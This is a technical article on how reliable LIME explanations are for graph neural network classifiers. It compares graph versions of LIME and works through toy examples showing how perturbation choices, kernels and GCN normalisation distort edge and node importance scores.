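# The reliability of LIME explanations for graph classifiers

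## Graph classifiers and how LIME explains a prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of a machine learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and tested it on text and image classifiers. The method makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs. It uses only the original model's outputs, so it works on any classifier, and researchers have since built versions for graph classifiers. A chemist whose model predicts that a molecule is mutagenic could use such a version to get a short list of the bonds behind the prediction. How far the chemist should trust the list depends on choices made at every step of the method, and the list doesn't show most of them.

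### Graphs and graph classifiers

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node usually has a row of numbers, called its features, which might encode an atom's element. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation, in which two tables describe a graph with n nodes. The feature matrix X has one row per node. The adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. If the edges have no direction, each edge appears as two entries in A, and removing it means setting both to 0.

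The usual graph classifier is a graph neural network (GNN), which works by message passing: in each round, every node combines its own vector of numbers with those of its neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round k for a node v as

aₖ(v) = AGGREGATE({hₖ₋₁(u) : u is a neighbour of v})

hₖ(v) = COMBINE(hₖ₋₁(v), aₖ(v))

Here hₖ(v) is the vector of node v after round k, and h₀(v) is its row of the feature matrix. AGGREGATE merges the vectors of v's neighbours into one, for instance by adding them, and COMBINE merges the result with v's own vector. Training sets the parameters of these functions. After k rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within k steps of it.

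That yields one vector per node, but a graph classifier must produce one output per graph. A pooling step, or readout, therefore combines the final vectors of all nodes into a single vector, from which the last part of the network computes class probabilities. The common readouts are the sum, the mean and the maximum, according to *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, the readout must give the same result for any node order. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) includes this requirement in its general description of such networks.

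In a small example graph, nodes a, b and c form a chain with edges a–b and b–c, and their single features are 1, 2 and 4. In one round of message passing, each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, which gives 3 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c. A sum readout returns 16. Without the edge b–c, the node values are 3, 3 and 4, and the readout returns 10. It returns 13 if only a–b is removed and 7 if both edges are removed.

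In node classification, by contrast, the model labels single nodes inside one graph and predicts each label from that node's own final vector, without pooling. A network with two rounds of message passing can use only what lies within two steps of the node, so Nerini and colleagues score explanations of node labels only on edges within reach. In graph classification, every edge can affect the output, so there are many more candidate edges for an explanation to include. Some methods with LIME in their name address only node classification.

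### How LIME arrives at a list of edges

LIME is what *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls a surrogate method. It replaces the classifier with a simple model in the neighbourhood of one input, then derives the explanation from the simple model.

The first step is to choose the components that LIME will switch on and off. For text these are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels. For a graph they can be edges, nodes or whole subgraphs. If the graph has d components, a string of d binary digits describes each altered copy, with 1 for each component kept and 0 for each one removed. A string of all ones represents the original graph.

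Next, LIME draws n such strings at random and builds the perturbed graph for each. In the image version, analysed mathematically in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), each component is kept with probability 1/2, independently of the others. This keep probability, p, is a setting, and the original LIME paper used a different scheme, which first draws at random how many components to pick and then which ones. The documentation for the lime software package gives default values for n of 1,000 samples for images and 5,000 for tables.

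In the third step, LIME runs the classifier on every perturbed graph and records the probability of the class being explained. If there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately.

LIME then gives each perturbed graph a weight, which is larger the closer the graph is to the original, and fits a linear model to the recorded outputs. With the penalty that the software uses by default, it looks for the numbers w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on that minimise

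Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ²)

The index i runs over the n perturbed graphs and j over the d components. The classifier's output on graph i is yᵢ, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if component j is still present in that graph and 0 if it has been removed. The surrogate's prediction for the same graph is w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ, so the first term is a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by the weight πᵢ. The intercept w₀ is the surrogate's prediction for a graph with every component removed. The coefficient wⱼ is how much the presence of component j raises or lowers the surrogate's prediction, and users read it as the component's importance.

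The weight depends on Dᵢ, the distance between perturbed graph i and the original, and on the kernel width σ. A small σ makes the weight drop off quickly, so that only slightly altered graphs count, whereas nearly all of them count when σ is large. The same σ can give a tiny neighbourhood or a very wide one, depending on the distance used. If D is the Euclidean distance between strings of zeros and ones, D² is the number of missing components, and at σ = 0.25 a graph that has lost a single edge gets the weight e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses this form of the kernel. The image explainer in the software also has a default width of 0.25, but it uses the cosine distance, and Garreau and Mardaoui give its kernel with an extra factor of 2 in the denominator. By their formula, a graph with 36 edges has a weight of 0.998 after losing one edge and 0.50 after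 losing half of them.

The last term of the objective is the ridge penalty, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Its strength, λ, is set to 1 in the software. Garreau and Mardaoui neglect the penalty in their analysis because it has little effect when there are 1,000 samples with sizeable weights. But under the narrow Euclidean kernel, the weights are so small that the penalty dominates, and Tan and colleagues found explanations close to zero as a result.

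Ribeiro and colleagues used a different penalty in the original paper, allowing at most K non-zero coefficients because people can't take in hundreds. Finding the best K components exactly is intractable, so they selected components with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refitted the selected ones by least squares. The package can also limit the number of components. By default, it adds them one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits all the components and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

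Finally, LIME ranks the components by the absolute value of their coefficients. A positive coefficient counts in favour of the class and a negative one against it. Users commonly look only at the top entries, say the first five or ten, or at those above some threshold.

The two edges in the chain of three nodes give four perturbed graphs, with outputs 16, 13, 10 and 7. A surrogate fitted without a penalty reproduces all four outputs exactly, with an intercept of 7 and coefficients of 3 for a–b and 6 for b–c. Each coefficient is how much the network's output drops when that edge is removed. The fit is exact because the toy network adds up the effects of its edges, which few real classifiers do.

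### Local fit, faithfulness and stability

"Reliable" can refer to any of four properties of a LIME explanation, and the literature does not always distinguish them. For example, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, use "stability issue" for variation caused by small changes in the input, random sampling, repeated runs or the underlying model. They add that a user who sees an explanation change often cannot tell which of these caused it.

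Local fit is how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the perturbed graphs. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to that of a constant guess at the mean output. LIME normally weights both errors by πᵢ. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the constant. R² can be negative on graphs not used for the fit, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) note for their unweighted version in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind next to the explanation. The software returns an R² with each fit, but it is easy to ignore.

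Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the classifier actually uses. It is harder to measure, because nobody knows what most trained networks actually use. One approach is to keep only the components that the explanation ranks highest, run the classifier on them, and measure how much the prediction changes. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) does this with the top 25% of components. Its unfaithfulness score is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here the class probabilities before and after the other components are removed. A score of 0 means that the prediction did not change. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for such explanations, points out that an "explanation" consisting of the entire input gets a perfect score. These scores are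 therefore meaningful only when the size of the explanation is fixed.

Rerun stability is how closely explanations of the same graph and classifier agree when only the random seed changes. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compute it as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs, which compares the pattern of the coefficients and ignores their overall size. The software lets users fix the seed, which makes every run identical. This helps them reproduce a result but hides any disagreement that other seeds would have revealed.

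Input stability is agreement between explanations of two nearly identical graphs that receive the same prediction. BAGEL tests it for graph classifiers by adding a few nodes or edges without changing the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues also require the network's outputs or internal vectors to stay close, and they take the largest change in the explanation over all such altered graphs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos have a related measure, "regularity", that compares each input with its nearest neighbours in the data without requiring the same prediction, so it can fall simply because the classifier has good reason to treat two neighbours differently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) scores robustness to changes in the graph separately from consistency across random initialisations.

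None of the stability scores compares an explanation with what the classifier does, so an explanation can be perfectly stable and still wrong. For example, a classifier applied to the earlier chain a–b–c might output 1 if node b has an even number of edges and 0 if it has an odd number. The output is then 1 with both edges or neither, and 0 with only one. LIME can use all four perturbed graphs, so there is no random sampling and every rerun gives the same result. If the graphs carry equal weight, the best linear fit has an intercept of 1/2 and both coefficients are 0. The explanation therefore assigns no importance to either edge, even though removing either one from the original graph flips the prediction. The R² of 0 shows that the linear model fits poorly, which a reader couldn't tell from the coefficients alone.

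Stable but uninformative explanations also occur in real benchmarks. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on feature attribution for GNNs, includes a baseline that selects features by frequency and ignores the model. It picks the same features with every seed, so its stability is perfect. Nerini and colleagues tested saliency, a method that ranks inputs by the gradient of the output, on models that classify edges. It scored 1.00 for stability but 0.51 for faithfulness, where they expect a random ranking to score 0.5. Their faithfulness test checks whether altering features in the order of the explanation degrades the output faster than altering them in random order. Ties count against the method, so 0.51 may somewhat understate its faithfulness. Neither result concerns LIME or whole-graph labels, but they are reason enough not to accept a stability score as evidence that an explanation is right.

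### A ring of six edges

The correct explanation of a trained network's prediction is rarely known. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even when chemists know which part of a molecule causes a property, a network may have learned to predict the property from something else. A classifier defined by a formula avoids this problem. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui used a "shape detector" that outputs 1 if all pixels of a given shape are lit up and 0 otherwise. In a graph, the shape can be a ring.

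Consider a graph with 36 edges, six of which form a closed ring. Number the ring edges 1 to 6 and the others 7 to 36. The components are the single edges, and zⱼ is 1 if edge j is present. The classifier is

f(z) = z₁ z₂ z₃ z₄ z₅ z₆

It outputs 1 when all six ring edges are present and 0 otherwise, regardless of the other thirty edges. For the original graph, it outputs 1.

The classifier is idealised in two ways. It outputs only 0 or 1, whereas a trained network would return probabilities in between. It also always recognises the ring, which an ordinary GNN may be unable to do. Xu and colleagues proved that message passing can distinguish only graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, an older procedure for comparing graphs, can also distinguish. That test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all the nodes have the same features.

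The correct explanation is known with certainty. The six ring edges have identical roles, so they should share one positive coefficient, and the other thirty edges should get 0. LIME cannot test every perturbed graph, as it could with the chain, because 36 edges allow 2³⁶ of them, or about 69 billion. A run with 5,000 samples covers at most about one in 14 million.

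## Versions of LIME built for graphs

Yuan and colleagues distinguish surrogate methods for graphs by how they sample and which simple model they fit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that most work on LIME variants has focused on the simple model. For graphs, the samples matter at least as much, because they determine what the explanation can rank. Some versions rank edges and others rank nodes. GraphLIME, the best-known version, does not rank edges or nodes and does not work on graph classifiers.

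### Neighbouring nodes as samples

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) explains a node classifier's prediction for a single node by listing the node features that matter most in that node's surroundings. If the nodes are scientific papers and the features record which words each paper contains, the explanation is a short list of words.

GraphLIME creates no perturbed graphs. Its samples are the nodes within N steps of v, each with its own features and the class probability that the GNN gives it. Yuan and colleagues consider the number of layers in the network a reasonable choice for N, since nothing further away can affect the prediction for v. For each feature k, GraphLIME computes how similar every pair of nodes i and j is on that feature. It does the same for the predictions y:

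Kₖ(i, j) = exp(−(xₖ(i) − xₖ(j))² / 2s²)

L(i, j) = exp(−(y(i) − y(j))² / 2t²)

The widths s and t are settings. Each of these tables has one row and one column per node. GraphLIME centres every table, so that its rows and columns sum to zero, and rescales it so that its squared entries sum to 1. With a bar for the result, it then looks for the coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on that minimise

½ ‖L̄ − Σₖ βₖ K̄ₖ‖² + ρ Σₖ βₖ, with every βₖ ≥ 0

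The double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared entries, and ρ is the strength of a lasso penalty. In words, the method looks for a few features such that nodes which resemble each other on those features also get similar predictions. This regression is called HSIC Lasso, after the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. Huang and colleagues show that the first term equals

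½ Σₖ Σₘ βₖ βₘ H(k, m) − Σₖ βₖ H(k, y) + ½

where H is the normalised criterion. The middle term rewards features on which the predictions depend, and the double sum penalises features that overlap.

Suppose v has four nodes in its neighbourhood, with predicted probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Feature 1 has the values 1, 1, 0, 0 on these nodes, and feature 2 has the values 1, 0, 1, 0. After centring and rescaling, the table for feature 1 is identical to the table for the predictions, so H(1, y) is 1. H(2, y) and H(1, 2) are both 0. The solution is β₁ = 1 − ρ and β₂ = 0, which correctly selects feature 1.

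The example also shows two ways these coefficients differ from LIME's. If feature 1 had the values 0, 0, 1, 1 instead, its table and β₁ would be the same. The coefficient therefore measures how strongly the predictions depend on a feature, but not whether the feature counts for or against the class. And if the data contained an exact copy of feature 1, the objective would determine only the sum of the two coefficients. The explanation could then list one feature and leave out the other, although the predictions depend equally on both.

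GraphLIME has the advantage of non-random sampling. Its objective is also convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum. But users can't increase the sample size as they can with LIME, because each node has a limited number of neighbours. In Cora, one of the two citation networks in the GraphLIME experiments, a node has 1,433 features and, on average, four direct neighbours. For a version of GraphLIME without the lasso penalty, *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) derives an upper bound on how much adding noise to the node features can change the coefficients.

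The method fails at its first step on a graph classifier, because the classifier returns one probability for the whole graph and the individual nodes have no predictions from which to compute L. Even with a substitute for L, the method would list only features, without any nodes or edges. Yuan and colleagues consider this a serious omission for node classification too.

Some later papers describe GraphLIME incorrectly. Heidari, Taslakian and Rabusseau (2023), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks Using Interpretable Local Surrogates*, write that it can handle only graph-level tasks, but Huang and colleagues designed it for node-level tasks. Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGraphLIME*, write that it selects subgraph patterns as well as features. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026), which studies how much explanations reveal about a private graph,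 uses GraphLIME as intended, to score the features of single nodes.

### Weakening edges

To explain the label of a whole graph, a method needs altered versions of that graph as samples. Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, stay close to the original LIME. They use edges as the components, but weaken them where LIME would remove them. For each sample, they select edges with equal probability and multiply all the messages that pass along a selected edge by a number between 0 and 1. The entry zᵢⱼ is this multiplier, or 1 for edges that were not selected.

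They then fit a linear model with a lasso penalty. In the notation of the previous section, with d edges, the loss is

Σᵢ πᵢ (w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where πᵢ = exp(−(d − Σⱼ zᵢⱼ)² / σ²)

The quantity d − Σⱼ zᵢⱼ is the total edge weight that the sample has lost, so one edge at zero counts the same as two edges at one half. The kernel squares this loss, which makes sample weights fall much faster than under the Euclidean kernel described earlier, which does not square the number of missing edges. In the graph with 36 edges and σ = 6, a sample that has lost six whole edges gets a weight of 0.37 here and 0.85 under the Euclidean kernel. For a sample that has lost 18 edges, the weights are 0.0001 and 0.61. A kernel width that works in one implementation can therefore be useless in another.

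Kasanishi and colleagues define an important edge as one that increases the output, so an edge with a large negative coefficient does not count as important. They applied the method to graph and node classification. The paper gives no values for the selection probability, the number of samples, σ or λ, and it doesn't say how to draw the multipliers between 0 and 1. Anyone reproducing the method would have to choose these themselves.

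Weakening an edge takes more access than LIME normally needs, because the network has to accept a weight for each edge, not just a different graph. A network trained only on edges that are fully present or absent may also react strangely to such weights. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a network classifies a graph correctly, but misclassifies it when the edges of the decisive motif are set to 0.9 and the remaining edges to 0.3, even though the motif is still the strongest part of the graph. Yuan and colleagues call the general problem "introduced evidence", meaning that a value other than 0 or 1 can add meaning or noise that was not in the original graph.

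### Removing nodes and edges

Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, remove components entirely. Their method, StructuralGraphLIME, keeps the HSIC Lasso from GraphLIME, which Yamada also co-wrote, but replaces the neighbouring nodes with perturbed graphs so that it can be used on graph classifiers. It also works on classifiers that label a series of graphs over time, where the components are nodes at particular time points.

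The rows and columns of each table now stand for perturbed graphs. For component j, an entry is 1 if the two graphs agree about j, meaning that both contain it or both lack it, and 0 if they disagree. The table L̄ compares the class probabilities that the classifier gives the two graphs. The method minimises

½ ‖L̄ − Σⱼ αⱼ K̄ⱼ‖² + penalty, with every αⱼ ≥ 0

and offers three penalties:

- L1: λ Σⱼ αⱼ
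- group: λ Σ_g ‖α_g‖, where α_g contains the coefficients of all components in group g and ‖α_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares
- fused: λ Σⱼ αⱼ + μ Σ |αᵤ − αᵥ|, where the second sum runs over all pairs of nodes u and v that share an edge

The L1 penalty selects components one at a time, while the group penalty tends to keep or drop a whole group together. Toyokuni and Yamada form the groups from random walks or from prior knowledge, such as the functional groups of a molecule. In the ring example, a group of the six ring edges would help a great deal, but supplying it requires guessing the answer beforehand. The fused penalty pulls the coefficients of adjacent nodes towards each other, so connected clusters can emerge from the fit without predefined groups.

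The method chooses what to remove either at random from the whole graph or only along a random walk. Removing a node also deletes its edges. Instead of removing anything, the method can add noise to node features. Toyokuni and Yamada preferred this for molecules because removal can produce graphs unlike any in the training data.

The objective contains no weight πᵢ for distance from the original graph. The samples stay close to the original because each has lost only a few components, two to four in the tests that used removal. If LIME keeps each edge with probability 1/2, all six ring edges survive in only one of 64 perturbed graphs on average. If a method instead removes exactly three of the 36 edges, the ring survives in 57% of them. Toyokuni and Yamada typically used 200 perturbed graphs plus the original. Among 200 perturbed graphs, about three would contain the whole ring in the first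 case and about 114 in the second. The second sample is more balanced, so it gives a regression much more information. However, the explanation covers only graphs that are nearly intact.

A sample of 200 was large for their test graphs. In one test, the graphs had at most 21 nodes and each sample removed two, so there were at most 210 different perturbed graphs. For larger graphs, Toyokuni and Yamada warn that too few samples lead to false positives. If the prediction depends on an unknown set of nodes, they estimate that completely removing this bias takes on the order of 2ⁿ samples for n nodes. If at most K nodes matter, their estimate is the number of ways to choose K nodes out of n, multiplied by 2ᴷ. The same formula gives about 125 million for six edges out of 36. A useful explanation may need far fewer samples than it takes to remove the bias completely.

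Nonlinearity, which users of the HSIC Lasso often give as a reason to prefer it to a linear surrogate, is less of an advantage when components are only present or absent. Two values always lie on a straight line, so a single component leaves nothing for a nonlinear model to capture, at least when the classifier's output also has just two values. The objective also adds up the components one by one, with no term for pairs. For the earlier chain a–b–c, whose classifier outputs 1 if node b has an even number of edges, the HSIC Lasso gives both edges a coefficient of 0, the same mistake the linear surrogate made. The nonlinearity can help when the components are continuous features or the outputs take many values.

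The strength of the penalty, λ, must also be chosen carefully. Toyokuni and Yamada selected values from 10⁻⁹ to 1 across their experiments and penalties. In the synthetic tests, they chose λ by searching on validation graphs whose important components they knew. People who want to explain a real classifier do not have such graphs.

### Adding noise to node features

Heidari and colleagues leave the structure of the graph alone. Their method, Interpretable Local Surrogates (ILS), adds independent Gaussian noise to every feature of every node, records the classifier's output, and repeats this N times. It then fits a linear model that may use the features of at most K nodes:

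minimise (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σᵥ wᵥ · xᵢᵥ)², with wᵥ ≠ 0 for at most K nodes v

Here xᵢᵥ is the noisy feature vector of node v in sample i, and wᵥ is a vector with one coefficient per feature. The constraint applies to whole nodes, so a node with ten features contributes all ten coefficients or none. Finding the best K nodes exactly is NP-hard, so Heidari and colleagues use a greedy procedure called group orthogonal matching pursuit. It starts with no nodes and repeatedly adds the one whose features best account for the remaining error, refitting the coefficients of all chosen nodes after each addition, until it has K nodes. This method doesn't use a distance kernel either. The size of the noise determines how wide a neighbourhood the explanation covers.

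ILS can explain graph, node and edge predictions, and the classifier never receives a broken graph. But because all the edges stay in place, ILS identifies the nodes whose features affect the output, not the edges the prediction needs. The ring classifier, for example, ignores features, so it outputs 1 for every sample and the samples contain no information about the ring. The surrogate, as written, also has no intercept, so it can reproduce this constant output only by giving some nodes non-zero coefficients, even though their features have no effect. Centring the data first would avoid this.

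Trained GNNs seldom ignore features so completely, because they compute their messages from node features. Heidari and colleagues argue that adding noise can therefore reveal structurally important nodes even if all nodes start with the same feature values. When graph labels depend only on structure and the features are random, they recommend adding the noise to the node vectors inside the network, after a round of message passing. This gave better results in their test with two shapes, but the method then no longer treats the classifier as a black box.

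The user also chooses which output to explain. Heidari and colleagues suggest that the logarithm of the class probability may suit a linear surrogate better than the probability itself. They also propose replacing the fixed K with a group lasso when the user doesn't know how many nodes to ask for. The user can set the lasso's strength by testing how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's outputs on fresh noisy samples, which doesn't require knowing the correct explanation.

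PGM-Explainer, a related method, also alters node features. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly perturbs the features of a few random nodes and records which nodes it perturbed and how the prediction changed. It then uses a statistical procedure to discard nodes that appear unrelated to the prediction, and fits a Bayesian network, a model of which variables depend on which others, to the rest. It works for graph classification but explains only nodes, not edges.

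### An ensemble of surrogates

All the methods so far return a single explanation, which doesn't show how much the next run might differ. QGraphLIME, by Jena and colleagues, returns a distribution of explanations. They built it for quantum graph neural networks, which run on a quantum computer or a simulation of one. These networks produce their output by measurement, so the same graph can give a different result each time.

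The method generates several sets of perturbed graphs by removing nodes at random or along random walks. It runs the network repeatedly on each graph to capture the measurement noise. It then fits one surrogate to each set, using the HSIC Lasso with either the L1 or the group penalty from StructuralGraphLIME. For each component, it reports how the surrogates differ:

- the top-k inclusion probability, which is the share of surrogates that rank the component among their k most important
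- the interquartile range of its scores, which is the width of the middle half

It also reports a flip probability, the share of trials in which the predicted label changes when that component alone is missing. This number does not depend on any surrogate. For the ring classifier, it would be 1 for each of the six ring edges and 0 for the other thirty, and computing it would take only 36 runs. However, the flip probability can miss important edges. If a graph contained two separate rings and the classifier needed only one of them, removing any single edge would not change the label, so the flip probability would be 0 for every edge.

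Jena and colleagues also calculate how many surrogates the ensemble needs. Let T be some number computed from each surrogate, such as a class probability or the score of one node. If the surrogates are independent and their number m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed cumulative distribution of T differs from the true one by at most ε at every point. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 185 surrogates. Covering the scores of 36 edges at once takes 364, since the 2 in the logarithm becomes 72. The guarantee is about how well the ensemble represents its own variation. If every surrogate has the same bias, more surrogates will only describe the biased scores more precisely.

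The same method can be used on an ordinary GNN, without a quantum computer. An ordinary GNN normally gives the same output for the same graph, so it needs to run only once on each perturbed graph. The surrogates still differ because the nodes to remove are chosen at random, and the inclusion probabilities then measure how stable the explanation is across reruns. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since a single explanation with 185 surrogates and 200 perturbed graphs for each needs 37,000 runs of the classifier. Jena and colleagues tested QGraphLIME on synthetic graphs of at most 16 nodes because simulating a quantum network for larger graphs would take too much memory and computing time.

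### Relatives with other weights or surrogates

GraphSVX switches nodes and features on and off and fits a weighted linear model, so its procedure looks much like LIME's. Its weights come from the theory of Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the players of a cooperative game. Golgoon, Franks and colleagues (2024), in *MBEXPLAINER*, give the weight of a sample in which |z| out of M components are switched on as

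π(z) = (M − 1) / (M · |z| · C(M − 1, |z|))

where C(M − 1, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| components out of M − 1. With 36 components, a sample that lacks one of them has a weight of 1/36. A sample with only one component left has the same weight, and one with 18 left has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹. LIME would give the nearly empty sample the least weight of the three. Even if two methods fit the same linear model to the same perturbed graphs, they can thus return different coefficients, because they average over different neighbourhoods.

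RelEx, another method related to LIME, explains node classification. It samples connected subgraphs around the target node and trains a second GNN to imitate the original on them. Because this surrogate is no easier to understand than the original, RelEx then searches for the edges that matter to the surrogate's prediction. Yuan and colleagues question the need for a surrogate, since the same search could run directly on the original network. They also note that it is unclear how RelEx would apply to graph classification.

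One reason to explain a surrogate instead of the original GNN is that many explanation methods use fractional edge weights while they search, and the original may handle these poorly. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* therefore trains a surrogate GNN to handle them and explains that network. The explanation applies to the original GNN only to the extent that the two networks agree.

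A surrogate can also cover the whole dataset. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025) lists DnX among the black-box methods of this kind. DnX trains a simpler GNN to imitate the original and takes its explanations from the copy. Heidari and colleagues consider it poorly suited to graph-level tasks, because one simple model has to reproduce the classifier on all inputs. A local surrogate has to do so only near the graph being explained.

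### The adjacency matrix as a table

The ordinary version of LIME for tables can also be applied to graphs. The user writes out the adjacency matrix as one row of numbers, and LIME returns a coefficient for every entry. Ciezobka, Falcó-Roget and colleagues (2024) obtained such coefficients for the connections between 100 brain regions in their study of stroke patients, *End-to-end Stroke imaging analysis, using reservoir computing-based effective connectivity*.

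This only makes sense if all graphs have the same nodes in the same order. Brain networks based on a common atlas meet this condition, so column 57 always stands for the connection between the same two regions. Molecules do not meet it because they differ in size and their atoms are numbered arbitrarily, so the same column would refer to unrelated bonds in different molecules.

The tabular explainer in the lime software also alters graphs differently from the graph versions. It redraws each column independently, using that column's statistics in the training data, instead of switching edges off. Perturbed graphs can therefore contain edges that the original graph lacks, and an absent edge can receive a large coefficient. This may help a neurologist who wants to know whether a missing connection contributed to a diagnosis, but the result is not a list of important edges in the original graph.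 If the row contains both matrix entries for an undirected edge, independent draws can give them different values, so the altered matrix may no longer describe an undirected graph. Using only the entries above the diagonal avoids this.

The number of columns is a bigger problem. A directed network of 100 nodes has 9,900 possible edges, nearly twice the 5,000 samples that the software uses by default for tables. With more coefficients than samples, infinitely many linear models fit the outputs equally well. The ridge penalty selects one of them, and the choice depends on the random samples.

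### The versions side by side

The table covers the methods that have LIME in their name or follow its procedure most closely. Four of the six can, or could with small changes, explain the label of a graph of any size or shape without edge weights or access to the classifier's internals. They are not interchangeable, because ILS ranks nodes by the effect of their features, while StructuralGraphLIME ranks them by the effect of their presence.

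Two methods would need small changes. Edge-weight LIME (Kasanishi and colleagues) would have to set its multipliers to exactly 0, which amounts to removing edges. QGraphLIME would have to run on an ordinary GNN.

| Version | Task | Components it ranks | How it alters the input | Surrogate | Sources of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | Node classification | Node features | No alteration; the samples are neighbouring nodes | HSIC Lasso | None in the sampling |
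| Edge-weight LIME | Graph and node classification | Edges | Scales the messages on randomly selected edges | Weighted linear model with a lasso penalty | Selection of edges, size of the multipliers |
| StructuralGraphLIME | Classification of graphs and graph series | Nodes or edges | Removes components at random or along walks, or adds noise to features | HSIC Lasso with an L1, group or fused penalty | Removals, walks, noise |
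| ILS | Graph, node and edge predictions | Nodes | Adds Gaussian noise to all node features | Linear model limited to K nodes | Noise |
| QGraphLIME | Graph classification with quantum GNNs | Nodes or edges | Removes nodes at random or along walks | Ensemble of HSIC Lasso models | Removals, walks, quantum measurement |
| Tabular LIME on a flattened matrix | Classification of graphs that share the same nodes | Matrix entries, including absent edges | Redraws each entry from training statistics | Weighted linear model with a ridge penalty | Redrawn values |

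## What removing nodes and edges does to a graph

A LIME coefficient can be read as a component's importance only if removing the component takes away nothing else and the classifier still gives a sensible output for the remaining graph. Both conditions often fail for graphs.

### Side effects of a single deletion

The graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most common GNNs, adjusts the strength of every message to the number of neighbours at both ends. It also gives each node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, so that the node keeps part of its own vector. The message between nodes u and v has the weight

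1 / √((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1))

where dᵤ and dᵥ are the degrees of the nodes, meaning how many neighbours they have, and the added 1 counts the self-loop. Between a node of degree 3 and a node of degree 2, the weight is 1/√12, or 0.289. If LIME deletes a different edge at the node of degree 3, its degree falls to 2 and the weight rises to 1/√9, or 0.333. The message that is still there has become 15% stronger. The surrogate's input records only which edges are present, so the fit credits this change to the deleted edge.

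The example graph has nodes a to e and edges a–b, a–c, a–d and b–e. Each node has one feature, which is 1 for nitrogen and 0 for any other element, and only b is a nitrogen. A GCN with one round of message passing and no trained parameters gives 0.289 for a, 0.333 for b, 0.408 for e, and 0 for c and d. The sum readout is 1.030 and the mean readout is 0.206. Node d adds nothing to the sum, and the messages along edge a–d are zero in both directions. The table shows how each of five alterations to d or its edge affects the output.

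| Change to the graph | Sum readout | Mean readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.030 | 0.206 |
| Delete the edge a–d | 1.075 | 0.215 |
| Multiply the messages on a–d by 0, with all other weights as before | 1.030 | 0.206 |
| Delete node d | 1.075 | 0.269 |
| Set the feature of d to 0 | 1.030 | 0.206 |
| Replace d with a nitrogen | 1.884 | 0.377 |

Deleting the edge or the node raises the output because a then has fewer neighbours, so the message from b gets more weight. With the mean readout, deleting d raises the output by 30%, mostly because the readout divides by four instead of five. Setting the feature to 0 changes nothing because it was already 0, so this test could not have shown that d matters. Replacing d with a nitrogen instead shows what the network would return if d were another element.

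If LIME uses all 16 perturbed graphs of the four edges with equal weights, the coefficients for the sum readout are 0.082 for b–e, −0.033 for a–c and a–d, and 0.000 for a–b. The edge a–b carries the nitrogen's message to a, but it ranks below two edges that carry nothing when the coefficients are compared by magnitude. Its coefficient is near zero because its presence also weakens b's self-loop and the message from b to e, and these losses almost exactly cancel the gains. The coefficients correctly describe the average effect of deletion on the output and are misleading only if read as a guide to which edges carry information.

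The cancellation is a coincidence of this graph, but the weights shift in every GCN. The effect is larger in a network that averages over neighbours. If a node loses one of three neighbours, the weight of each remaining neighbour rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Networks that add up neighbours' vectors do not have this side effect.

### Deleted nodes and the readout

Deleting a node also deletes its edges, so the node's coefficient in LIME's linear model combines the effect of its features with the effect of the paths that ran through it. An edge remains only if both of its endpoints do, so if LIME keeps each node independently with probability 1/2, the perturbed graph has on average half of the original nodes but only a quarter of the edges.

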